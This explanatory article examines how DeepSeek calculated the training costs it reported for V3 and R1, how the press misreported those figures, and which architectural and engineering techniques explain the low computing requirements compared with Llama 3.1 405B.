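# DeepSeek's cost-efficiency claims and what they implied about the gap with frontier AI

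## The January 2025 announcement and the terms needed to judge it

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3 and, in a technical report, put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. In January 2025 it released a second model, R1, and described it as equal to o1, then among the strongest models from the US company OpenAI. One week later, shares in Nvidia, the US company whose chips most AI developers use, fell by 17% in a day. Many investors, journalists and politicians concluded that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at the time, had become cheap to build, and that this had shrunk US companies' lead.

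### From a hedge fund to a market fall

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, the fund bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted chip exports to China, and spun DeepSeek off in 2023. High-Flyer itself paid for the new company because outside investors saw no business model in it. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran both firms. In January 2025 they still shared staff and computing resources, which makes it hard to say what DeepSeek alone had spent.

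V3 came out on 26 December 2024. DeepSeek's public announcement (2024) gave the model's size, speed and prices, but the training cost appeared only in the technical report. R1, a reasoning model, which generates a long stretch of intermediate working before its answer, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) again announced prices and test results without a training cost. By 25 January users had downloaded the company's chatbot app 1.6 million times, and it ranked first in the iPhone app stores of the US, the UK, China and several other countries, according to figures collected for Bloomberg by Rai and Purnell (2025) in *What is China's DeepSeek*.

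DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million had been public for a month when the shares fell on Monday, 27 January. Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, a stock market record. Broadcom, another chip company, finished 17.4% lower, while Microsoft lost 2.1% and Google's parent Alphabet 4.2%, as DW reported. Meta ended the day higher. Electricity producers also fell, with Constellation Energy down 20% by mid-afternoon (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, Fortune). Investors marked down the companies that sell chips and power to AI developers much more than the companies that buy them. The pattern fits a fear that AI would need less computing power than investors had assumed.

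### How developers make a model and count the computing

A language model processes text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers that developers adjust during training and that determine what the model generates. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, called its active parameters, to process each token.

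Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text, 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, and its parameters gradually change to improve its predictions of the next token. In post-training, developers train the resulting base model further on a much smaller scale, using example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3's base model, so R1 depends on V3's pre-training and the money DeepSeek spent on it. *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's paper on the method, describes how the model attempted mathematical and programming problems and earned a reward when an automatic check found the answer correct.

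Inference is the use of a finished model to generate outputs. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time a user asks a question.

Developers train and run these models on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pre-training at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips.

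GPU-hours measure time on the hardware. FLOP measure the work itself: one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, and a training run takes an astronomical number of them. The usual rule of thumb is six FLOP per active parameter per token, of which two go on passing the token through the model and four on computing the corrections to its parameters. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, applied the rule to V3's pre-training:

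6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The same number of FLOP can take more or fewer GPU-hours, depending on how long chips wait for data from one another. To convert GPU-hours into dollars, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

The type of GPU also matters, because US export controls limited which ones Chinese companies could buy. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip until late 2024, belongs to the company's Hopper generation. Nvidia made two weaker versions of it for China as the controls tightened. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but, by Epoch AI's figures, exchanges data with neighboring chips at less than half the speed, which is a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together. US rules barred its sale to China in 2023. The H20, which Chinese companies could still buy in January 2025, calculates far more slowly than the H100 but has more and faster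 memory, which suits it to inference. DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s. Commentators often blurred these distinctions. For instance, an estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips circulated as a claim about 50,000 H100s.

V3 and R1 are open-weight models, meaning that DeepSeek published their parameters and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. News coverage usually called them "open source", as did DeepSeek. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes the two terms more strictly, because DeepSeek did not release its training data. Outsiders can use open weights to test how well a model performs and how much hardware it needs to run, but the weights contain no record of what the developer spent. Outsiders can only assess, as Epoch AI did, whether the reported computing is plausible for a model of that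 design.

### The caveat and how it fell away

The V3 report gives the $5.576 million figure and its limits in the same paragraph. DeepSeek wrote that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a version of a model without one of its components to find out how much that component contributes. The figure is therefore the cost of only the final training run, which produced the released model. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, so it also excludes salaries.

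Few public accounts in late January mentioned this exclusion, and several attributed the figure to the wrong model. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, wrote that DeepSeek said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million. Both figures were for V3. TechSpot also attributed the V3 report's figures of 2,048 H800s and $5.576 million to R1, in an article about a much higher estimate of DeepSeek's spending.

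In an early version of CNN's *A shocking Chinese AI advancement called DeepSeek is sending US stocks plunging*, Goldman and Egan wrote that DeepSeek had spent $5.6 million training its newest model, which they identified as R1. Within a day they had changed this to $5.6 million "on computing power for its base model", which is much closer to what DeepSeek had written.

Scientific American also revised its article *Why DeepSeek’s AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S* on 28 January to clarify R1's reported cost. The revised article still included a suggestion from Ashlesha Nesarikar, an outside executive, that the sum might represent the fine-tuning of an existing model. According to the V3 report, however, nearly all of the GPU-hours went into pre-training a new model.

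Accurate accounts of the figure were available at the time. A Reuters explainer that RNZ (2025) published on 28 January attached it to V3 and described it as computing power. The investor Gavin Baker quoted the exclusion on X on the day of the market fall, and McKenna reported his post lower down in the article that credited the sum to R1. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had argued in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the last training run is a poor basis for estimating what such models cost. He later added a note saying that his complaint was mostly with the public reaction, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusion openly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was still making the point in February, when he told Bloomberg Television that DeepSeek seemed to have reported only "the cost of the final training round". Fortune (2025)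 presented his remark as a rebuttal of the company's claim.

Journalists probably applied V3's training cost to R1 because R1 was the news and V3's figure was the only one available. DeepSeek disclosed R1's own cost months later, in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), as $294,000 on top of the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was the first time the number had been made public. Adding the cost of V3's run gives about $5.9 million, so the journalists who wrote "under $6 million" for R1 were close to the total, though they could not have known it. Leaving out the exclusion did more damage, because without it the cost of one run looks like the cost of developing a model.

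### Five meanings of "cost"

By the end of January, people were using "cost" for at least five quantities. The narrowest is the cost of the final training run. A company's total spending on research and hardware is far broader and includes experiments, failed runs, staff, data and chip purchases. Comparisons often set one against the other. In both versions of their story, Goldman and Egan compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million for the final training run with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that US companies spend on AI technologies. Scientific American made a closer comparison, citing a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. But GPT-4 was an older model, and it is unclear what Altman counted.

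The remaining quantities concern the use of a model after training. The price per token is what a developer charges its customers, usually quoted per million tokens, with a higher rate for output (the text the model produces) than for input (the text the customer sends). The Nightly's *DeepSeek’s AI claims have shaken the world* lists DeepSeek's prices for R1 as $0.55 for input and $2.19 for output, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. The cost of serving is what the developer itself pays, in chips and electricity, to generate those tokens. Customers see only the price, which can be low because serving is efficient or because the company is willing to earn little or nothing. The two are easy to confuse. Hancheng Cao of Emory University told Scientific American that running R1 cost a tenth as much as running similar models. He attributed this to its lower need for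 computing power, which affects the cost of serving, but then described the benefit to researchers and start-ups, most of whom would be paying a provider's price.

Cost per task is what a user pays for all the tokens a model processes and generates while completing one piece of work. The price per token can be a poor guide to it, especially for reasoning models, which may generate thousands of tokens before they answer. If one model costs a tenth as much per token as another but needs five times as many tokens for the same job, the user saves only 50%, even though the price per token is 90% lower.

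### The two claims at issue

The first claim was that frontier AI had become cheap. According to Rai and Purnell, investors sold shares because they had bet for two years that better AI would require ever more advanced chips, and DeepSeek seemed to have reached comparable performance with less sophisticated chips and less money. If so, it was hard to see why Meta and Microsoft should each commit $65 billion or more to capital spending in a single year. DW quoted President Donald Trump as saying that a much less expensive method was good "because you don't have to spend as much money".

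The second claim was that the US lead had therefore shrunk. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for US industry (Fortune, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, 2025). Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, disagreed, arguing that a competitive chatbot was a much smaller achievement than the infrastructure US companies were building.

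Inferring a smaller US lead from cheap training depends on an assumption about where the lead came from. US companies had more money and better chips than their Chinese rivals, and the US government had designed its export controls to keep it that way. If a few million dollars and second-rate chips were enough to build a frontier model, those advantages would matter less. But either claim could be true without the other. DeepSeek might have caught up by spending far more than the headline figure, in which case the lead would have narrowed without AI becoming cheap. Or training might have become cheaper for every developer at once, including US companies, without changing their relative positions.

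## How DeepSeek's reported training costs were calculated

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million figure by multiplying GPU-hours by a rental price. Outsiders can check only the GPU-hours, by comparing them roughly with the size of the model. The rental price is a convention, and the calculated cost is proportional to it. DeepSeek used the same method for the R1 figure it published in September 2025.

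### Three stages at $2 an hour

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides V3's training into three stages. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Context extension took another 119,000. In this stage, DeepSeek trained the model on longer texts, which raised the amount it could process at once from about 4,000 tokens to about 128,000. Post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about two and a half hours on the whole cluster of 2,048 chips.

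| Stage | GPU-hours | At $1 an hour | At $2 (DeepSeek's assumption) | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $2.664 million | $5.328 million | $7.992 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.119 million | $0.238 million | $0.357 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.005 million | $0.010 million | $0.015 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $2.788 million | $5.576 million | $8.364 million |

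With every chip in constant use, the three stages would have taken 57 days. Pre-training makes up 96% of the total, so mistakes about the other stages hardly affect it. Allen, in *Written Testimony*, to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, described the $5.576 million as covering pre-training alone. In fact it includes V3's post-training, but that adds only $10,000. (DeepSeek also used outputs from an early R1-series model at this stage, and 5,000 GPU-hours can hardly include the training of that model.)

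According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, so the $2 rate is an assumed rental price for the same chips, not what the company paid. Other assumptions are just as defensible. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.42 an hour, before any profit for a rental company. At that rate, training V3 would have cost $3.96 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes a rate of about $1.16 an hour.

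Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost that much only at about $36 per hour, which is higher than any realistic price. Anyone who thinks the run really cost many times more than reported therefore has to dispute the number of GPU-hours.

### Whether the hours fit the model

The rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token puts V3's pre-training at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing this by the reported pre-training time gives the speed at which each chip must have worked:

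3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion FLOP per second

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), puts the computation at about 250 billion FLOP per token, slightly more than the 222 billion the rule gives. The rule leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. V3's published dimensions imply about 30 billion FLOP per token for this, which accounts for the difference. By DeepSeek's count, each chip averaged about 385 trillion FLOP per second.

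A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in FP8, which uses 8 bits per number and in theory runs twice as fast as the more usual 16-bit format, BF16. Patel and Nishball's results for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, imply that an H100 peaks at roughly 1,900 trillion FLOP per second in FP8, and so about 950 trillion in BF16. The H800 should have the same peaks, since the only cut in calculating speed that Zhao and colleagues mention is in FP64, a 64-bit format that matters for scientific simulation but not for training language models.

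DeepSeek's chips therefore ran at 18% to 20% of their FP8 peak, or 36% to 41% of their BF16 peak. Both ranges are only approximate measures of efficiency, because the company kept attention and some other operations in higher-precision formats. But both are well within what other developers achieve.

Patel and Nishball report benchmarks for Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on as many as 2,304 H100s. The chips reached about 43% of their peak in FP8 and 54% in BF16. For a smaller Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the FP8 figure on 2,048 chips was 35.5%. Conditions were favorable because the tests used Nvidia's own cluster and scripts, and both Llama models are dense, so every token uses all of the parameters. A mixture of experts has to send tokens between chips. DeepSeek had to do this over the H800's slower links, and it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on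 each chip to manage the traffic.

Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B is a better comparison than the benchmarks. According to Patel and Nishball, it reached 41% of peak BF16 speed on 16,000 H100s. That is about 390 trillion FLOP per second per chip, almost exactly the speed that DeepSeek's GPU hours imply. So the V3 figure is low because the model needed far less computation per token, about 250 billion FLOP against 2,448 billion for Llama 3 405B by Zhao and colleagues' count, and not because the chips ran unusually fast.

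The context-extension hours look reasonable too. DeepSeek ran two phases of 1,000 training steps, and each phase covered about 63 billion tokens. At the pre-training rate, the two phases would have taken 23,000 GPU-hours, about a fifth of the 119,000 reported. Longer texts explain much of the difference, because each token requires more attention computation when more tokens precede it. V3's dimensions imply roughly three times as much computation per token as in pre-training, and much of the extra computation was attention, which DeepSeek did not run in FP8.

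The formula in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model like V3, within about 10% of the reported total. DeepSeek's total is therefore typical for a model of that design. But the formula starts from the design that DeepSeek published, so its estimate is not independent evidence of what happened on the cluster.

### What outsiders can verify

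Only the model's size can be checked directly, by downloading V3 and counting its parameters. V3 is a mixture of experts, a model containing many sub-networks called experts, each of which has about 44 million parameters in V3. There are 257 experts in each of 58 layers, which together hold 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. A token passes through nine experts in each of these layers, which accounts for 23 billion of the 37 billion active parameters. Most of the other active parameters belong to attention, which every token uses.

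DeepSeek is the only source for the token count. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* notes that 14.8 trillion is close to the amount given by the Chinchilla rule of thumb. Under that rule, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 13.4 trillion tokens for a model with 671 billion parameters. This match is weak evidence for the reported count because applying the same rule to V3's 37 billion active parameters gives only 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the reported number.

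The V3 report gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying this by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported pre-training total of 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek presumably derived one of these numbers from the other, so they don't corroborate each other either.

The speed test can identify a reported GPU-hour figure that is too low to be feasible, but it can't detect an understated figure that is still feasible. At the Llama 3 405B benchmark speed, V3's pre-training would have taken about 1.1 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported more than twice that. The reported numbers could therefore be wrong by a factor of two and still pass. If V3 had processed twice as many tokens in the same hours, each chip would have needed to run at about 36% of its FP8 peak, which is still below the benchmark. If the token count is right but the true hours were double,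 the chips ran at 9% of peak, which would be wasteful but possible.

The known dates only slightly narrow the range of possible lengths for the training run. *DeepSeek-R1* gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff, and DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December. A 57-day run would fit between those dates, but so would one twice as long.

Failed runs are even harder to check. According to the V3 report, training was "remarkably stable", with no irrecoverable jumps in the model's error and no rollbacks, in which developers return to an earlier saved copy and repeat the work from there. Zhao and colleagues add that DeepSeek tested its techniques on smaller models before combining them in a single full-scale run. That would make a smooth run more likely, but the finished parameters would not show whether the company had repeated part of the work. Repeating a tenth of pre-training would have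 cost another $533,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. An abandoned earlier attempt could have cost much more, and DeepSeek might not have counted it as part of V3's "official training".

The type of chip is also in dispute. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export controls began, while Nvidia said that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. The dispute matters a great deal for judging the controls but less for the cost of V3, because the two chips calculate at the same speed. H100s would have lost less time to communication between chips, but the reported hours suggest a slower run on H800s.

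### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek published its cost figure for R1 with the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025), whose supplement includes a table of training costs. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* lists the chips and hours used to calculate those costs.

The total covers two models. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. It then trained R1, using example answers and reinforcement learning. Both runs used 512 H800s.

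| Item | Chips × hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Multiplying the figures gives the reported total, though the length of the R1 run is stated inconsistently. *DeepSeek-R1* describes it as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four days is 96 hours, which would add about $16,000. As with V3, the assumed price matters more. The total would be $147,000 at $1 per GPU-hour and $441,000 at $3.

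Some news reports gave the full cost alongside the training time for only part of the work. A Reuters story carried by CTV News put the cost at $294,000 and the training time at 80 hours on 512 chips. Those hours account for only $82,000 of the total, more than two-thirds of which was spent on R1-Zero.

R1-Zero's hours can be checked in the same way as V3's, though less precisely. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and the model learned from 512 answers in each step, so it produced about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek does not give their average length in tokens, but the examples it later collected from a partly trained R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in programming. At 7,000 tokens per answer, R1-Zero would have generated about 37 billion tokens, or 0.25% of V3's pre-training data.

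Each of these tokens needs about ten FLOP per active parameter: two to generate it, six to train on it, and two to pass it through a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek used to keep R1-Zero from changing too much at once. This comes to 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or about 38 trillion per second for each chip, a ninth of the speed in V3's pre-training. A much lower speed is to be expected because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, a model generating text one token at a time is limited mainly by how fast the chip can read its memory, so much of the chip's calculating power goes unused. The reported hours therefore seem ample for the job.

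The $294,000 covers only the step from V3's base model to R1, which accounts for about 5% of the two models' combined GPU-hours. But DeepSeek had published the base model's parameters, so another company could attempt that step without paying for V3's pre-training.

### SemiAnalysis's suspicion

The original R1 paper did not state how much computing power was used. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that this was "not an accident". They believed that reinforcement learning and creating training examples must both have taken a great deal of computing power, and that publishing the amount would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its public story suggested.

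If the later disclosure is accurate, the second part of this argument fails. The runs used 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that DeepSeek had already said it used to train V3. The full cluster could have completed all 147,000 GPU-hours in three days. Publishing the numbers in January would not have revealed a hidden stock of chips, and would probably have strengthened the impression that DeepSeek's costs were low.

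The smallest item in the cost table is the most relevant to the first part. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU-hours to create example answers, and it ended up with about 805,000 examples containing 4.3 billion tokens. That is 240 tokens kept per second per chip. The chips must have generated more than this, because for reasoning questions DeepSeek sampled several answers and kept only the correct ones. Whether 5,000 hours is plausible depends on how many answers it discarded. Even if the true number of hours were ten times higher, R1's total cost would rise by only $90,000.

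The disclosure leaves out some of the work on R1. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s, but gives no hours for those experiments. According to CTV News, the company had not previously acknowledged owning A100s. The Nature supplement also describes unsuccessful attempts, but the cost table has no entry for them. Peer reviewers can ask a company for such numbers, but they do not normally audit its computing records.

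The R1 figures are little help in estimating how many GPUs DeepSeek had in total, because a company with either 2,000 chips or the 50,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated could have trained R1 in the reported time.

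## Why the V3 training run needed so little computing power

Meta used about eleven times as many GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model that commentators most often compared with V3, as DeepSeek used to train V3. Almost all of the difference comes from Llama using more parameters per token, since the chips worked at about the same speed. DeepSeek's other techniques either kept that speed from dropping or made the model better for the same computation.

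### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released the model in July 2024, five months before V3. It trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3 family. Training took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, according to Meta's model description, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces. The FLOP figures below assume six FLOP per active parameter per token, a rule that *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also applies to a dozen models.

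| | DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| FLOP per GPU-second | 343 trillion | 341 trillion | 1.0 |

Parameters and tokens together account for a factor of 11.5, and the GPU-hours differ by a factor of 11.6, so almost none of the difference is due to faster chips.

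The near-perfect match in speed is partly coincidence. Meta's figure is the total GPU time for training the model, so it may include post-training and time lost to breakdowns. Faulty GPUs alone interrupted the run at least 148 times. While training was under way, Meta measured between 380 and 430 trillion FLOP per second on each chip, depending on the configuration. DeepSeek measured 385 trillion for V3, including attention, so by these measurements Meta's chips were, if anything, slightly faster.

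Training with less computation is only a saving if the resulting model is as good. DeepSeek tested both base models in its own evaluation framework, and V3 scored higher on most benchmarks. It scored 61.6% against Llama's 49.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 87.1% against 84.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama did better on a reading comprehension test, by 56.8% to 51.3%, and was marginally better at predicting ordinary text. V3's lead in mathematics and programming may come partly from its training text, in which DeepSeek had raised the share of both.

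The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B also favors V3 because Llama took an unusually large amount of computation to train for what it could do. Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat Llama on MMLU and MATH in the same DeepSeek tests. Zhao and colleagues put a dense 72-billion-parameter model at 394 billion FLOP per token. With Qwen's 18 trillion training tokens, that comes to 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of Llama's total and only twice V3's. Qwen was much weaker on factual knowledge, though, correctly answering 71.9% of the questions in a trivia test called TriviaQA, while Llama and V3 both answered about 83%. Llama, the dense model that matched V3 on that test, took about eleven times as much computation to train as V3.

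### Many small experts

In each layer of a typical language model, a feed-forward network comes after attention and processes each token separately. In most of V3's layers, 256 "routed" experts and one shared expert take its place. A small router gives every routed expert a score for the token:

score = sigmoid(u · e)

Here u is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, e is a list that the model has learned for the expert, and the sigmoid function turns their product into a score between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, along with the shared expert, which processes every token. The layer then adds up the outputs, weighting those of the eight routed experts in proportion to their scores.

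V3's mixture-of-experts design lets a model have more parameters without a proportional increase in the computing power needed to train it. All 671 billion parameters can store what the model learns, but the model uses only 5.5% of them to process each token. That fits the TriviaQA results, where V3 matched a dense model with eleven times as many active parameters.

DeepSeek credits the idea to work by Google researchers from 2017 onward, and the French company Mistral had already released open-weight models that used it. DeepSeek's variation used more and smaller experts and set some aside as shared. DeepSeek had tried this in its previous model, V2, which used 8.9% of its parameters per token, and took the approach further in V3.

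Meta rejected a mixture-of-experts design in favor of a dense one "to maximize training stability", which may have been reasonable for a run on 16,000 chips. DeepSeek reported that V3 trained without a single rollback, which shows that the risk of instability was manageable in at least one run.

DeepSeek did not directly measure its largest saving, which came from using a mixture of experts. The ablation experiments in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* cover load balancing, multi-token prediction and FP8, but none compares V3 with a dense model trained on the same data. The evidence comes from comparing different companies' models, which also differ in data and age. Nathan Lambert gave some independent support in Interconnects, where he wrote that his own team had found mixtures of experts to perform better per FLOP when it trained OLMoE.

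### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the rest of the cluster has to wait for the chips that hold the popular ones. Developers usually prevent this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use, to the quantity that training minimizes. If the penalty is too strong, the model learns to spread tokens evenly but predicts text less well.

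DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias. The router adds this bias to the expert's score when choosing the top eight, but not when weighting their outputs. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underused one by the same amount. DeepSeek calls the method "auxiliary-loss-free", although it kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

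To test the method, DeepSeek trained pairs of models that differed only in how they balanced the load. In the larger pair, with 229 billion parameters each, the new method raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7% to 74.5%, and on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2% to 46.3%. The MMLU score fell from 68.3% to 67.2%. The gains were modest, and they do not make training faster by themselves.

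A further experiment suggests that the benefit comes from balancing across a whole batch of texts, rather than from the bias itself. The conventional penalty encourages balance within each text, whereas the bias requires it only across the batch, so experts can specialize in a subject. When DeepSeek applied an ordinary penalty to whole batches, small models reached the same error as with the bias (2.253 in both cases, against 2.258 for the conventional penalty). Other developers could probably have obtained most of the benefit by applying their existing penalty to whole batches.

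DeepSeek researchers had published the bias method a few months before V3. There is no public record of another laboratory using it earlier.

### Arithmetic in eight bits

FP8 doubles the chips' peak speed, and its numbers also take up half as much memory and link capacity as BF16 numbers.

Accuracy is hard to maintain with 8-bit numbers because each can represent only a narrow range of values. Software has to rescale each set of numbers to fit that range, and if one value is exceptionally large, the scale needed to fit it makes the small values lose most of their precision. DeepSeek limited this loss by scaling numbers in small groups. It used a separate scale for every 128 of the intermediate values that pass through the model and for every 128-by-128 block of parameters.

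The chips are a second source of error. When an H800 adds up a long series of FP8 products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a preliminary test on sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2%. Its software therefore moved the partial total to more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

DeepSeek compared the result with BF16 training on two models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 versions, a difference DeepSeek considers no larger than the random variation between runs. When the engineers used the coarser 128-by-128 scaling blocks for one set of corrections that training passes back through the layers, a 16-billion-parameter model failed to learn.

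The company did not publish a comparable measurement of speed. It states only that FP8 "theoretically doubles" the speed of the multiplications. The real gain must be smaller, because attention and several other operations stayed in higher precision, and rescaling takes time. Meta's chips ran just as fast in BF16 as V3's did in FP8, but this doesn't show how much FP8 helped. A mixture of experts loses time to communication that a dense model does not, and FP8 may have made up for that loss.

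Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time before V3, and researchers had published a few trials. Zhao and colleagues write that no large open model had been trained this way before. Patel and colleagues assert that leading US laboratories had used FP8 training "for some time", but they name no laboratories and give no source. Meta did not use it to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B.

### Hiding the communication

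V3's experts do not fit on one chip, so DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer across 64 chips in eight servers. Every token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to be sent back. The V3 report puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1. If the chips had computed and communicated in turn instead of at the same time, they would have spent roughly half their time waiting. Pre-training would have taken about 5.3 million GPU-hours instead of 2.7 million, and the advantage over Llama would have shrunk from elevenfold to about sixfold.

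DeepSeek used a scheduling method called DualPipe to reduce the time chips spent waiting for data. Large training runs commonly use a pipeline, in which each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its results to the next group. Small batches of text move forward through the pipeline to produce predictions and then backward to produce corrections. DualPipe pairs a forward batch with a backward batch on the same chips, so the chips can compute for one batch while transferring data for the other. It also feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline.

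A pipeline also wastes time because some groups sit idle at the start and end of each step, when no work has reached them yet. DeepSeek gives formulas for this idle time under three schedules. Below, F is the time for a forward batch, B is the time for a backward batch, and W is the part of B spent computing corrections to the parameters. The last column applies the formulas to V3's 16 groups, assuming that B is twice F, W equals F, and an overlapped pair takes F + B.

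| Schedule | Idle time with 16 groups | With these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (1F1B) | 15 × (F + B) | 45F |
| Zero Bubble (ZB1P), an earlier method | 15 × (F + B − 2W) | 15F |
| DualPipe | 7 × (overlapped pair + B − 3W) | 14F |

By this measure, DualPipe is far better than the standard schedule but hardly better than Zero Bubble, so its main contribution was probably hiding communication. Zhao and colleagues later found that idle time still took up 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second training step, or about 10%.

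The engineers also reduced the traffic itself. Chips in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's connection, which in practice carries about 160 gigabytes per second on the H800, while the network between servers carries 50. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts in at most four of the eight servers. A token crosses the slower network once for each server, and NVLink then distributes it to the chips that hold its experts. Sending tokens to the experts in FP8 instead of BF16 halved the traffic in that direction.

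Pipelines that run in both directions date from at least 2021, and DeepSeek cites that work. Lambert mentions skeptics who pointed out that high-performance computing specialists had optimized their systems this way for years. DeepSeek published no results from a run without the overlap, so the sixfold figure above is an estimate from its 1:1 ratio, not a test result.

### Predicting two tokens at once

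During training, V3 had an extra module, about the size of one layer, that predicted the token after the next one. This added computation to every training step, but DeepSeek hoped the model would learn more from each text and end up better than one trained in the ordinary way on the same amount of data.

DeepSeek again tested this by training pairs of models. In a pair with 229 billion parameters each, trained on 540 billion tokens, the extra prediction raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7% and GSM8K from 72.3% to 74.0%, while MMLU fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain there amounts to about 15 more correct answers. The models' accuracy at predicting ordinary text hardly changed. These results are hard to convert into GPU-hours saved. The module has a clearer use after training, when it can help the model generate text faster.

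Researchers at Meta had proposed multi-token prediction earlier in 2024, and DeepSeek cites their paper as its inspiration. DeepSeek changed the method so that the model makes two predictions in sequence instead of independently. Patel and colleagues describe V3 as using the technique "at a scale not seen before". Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on ordinary next-token prediction.

### How much of this was new

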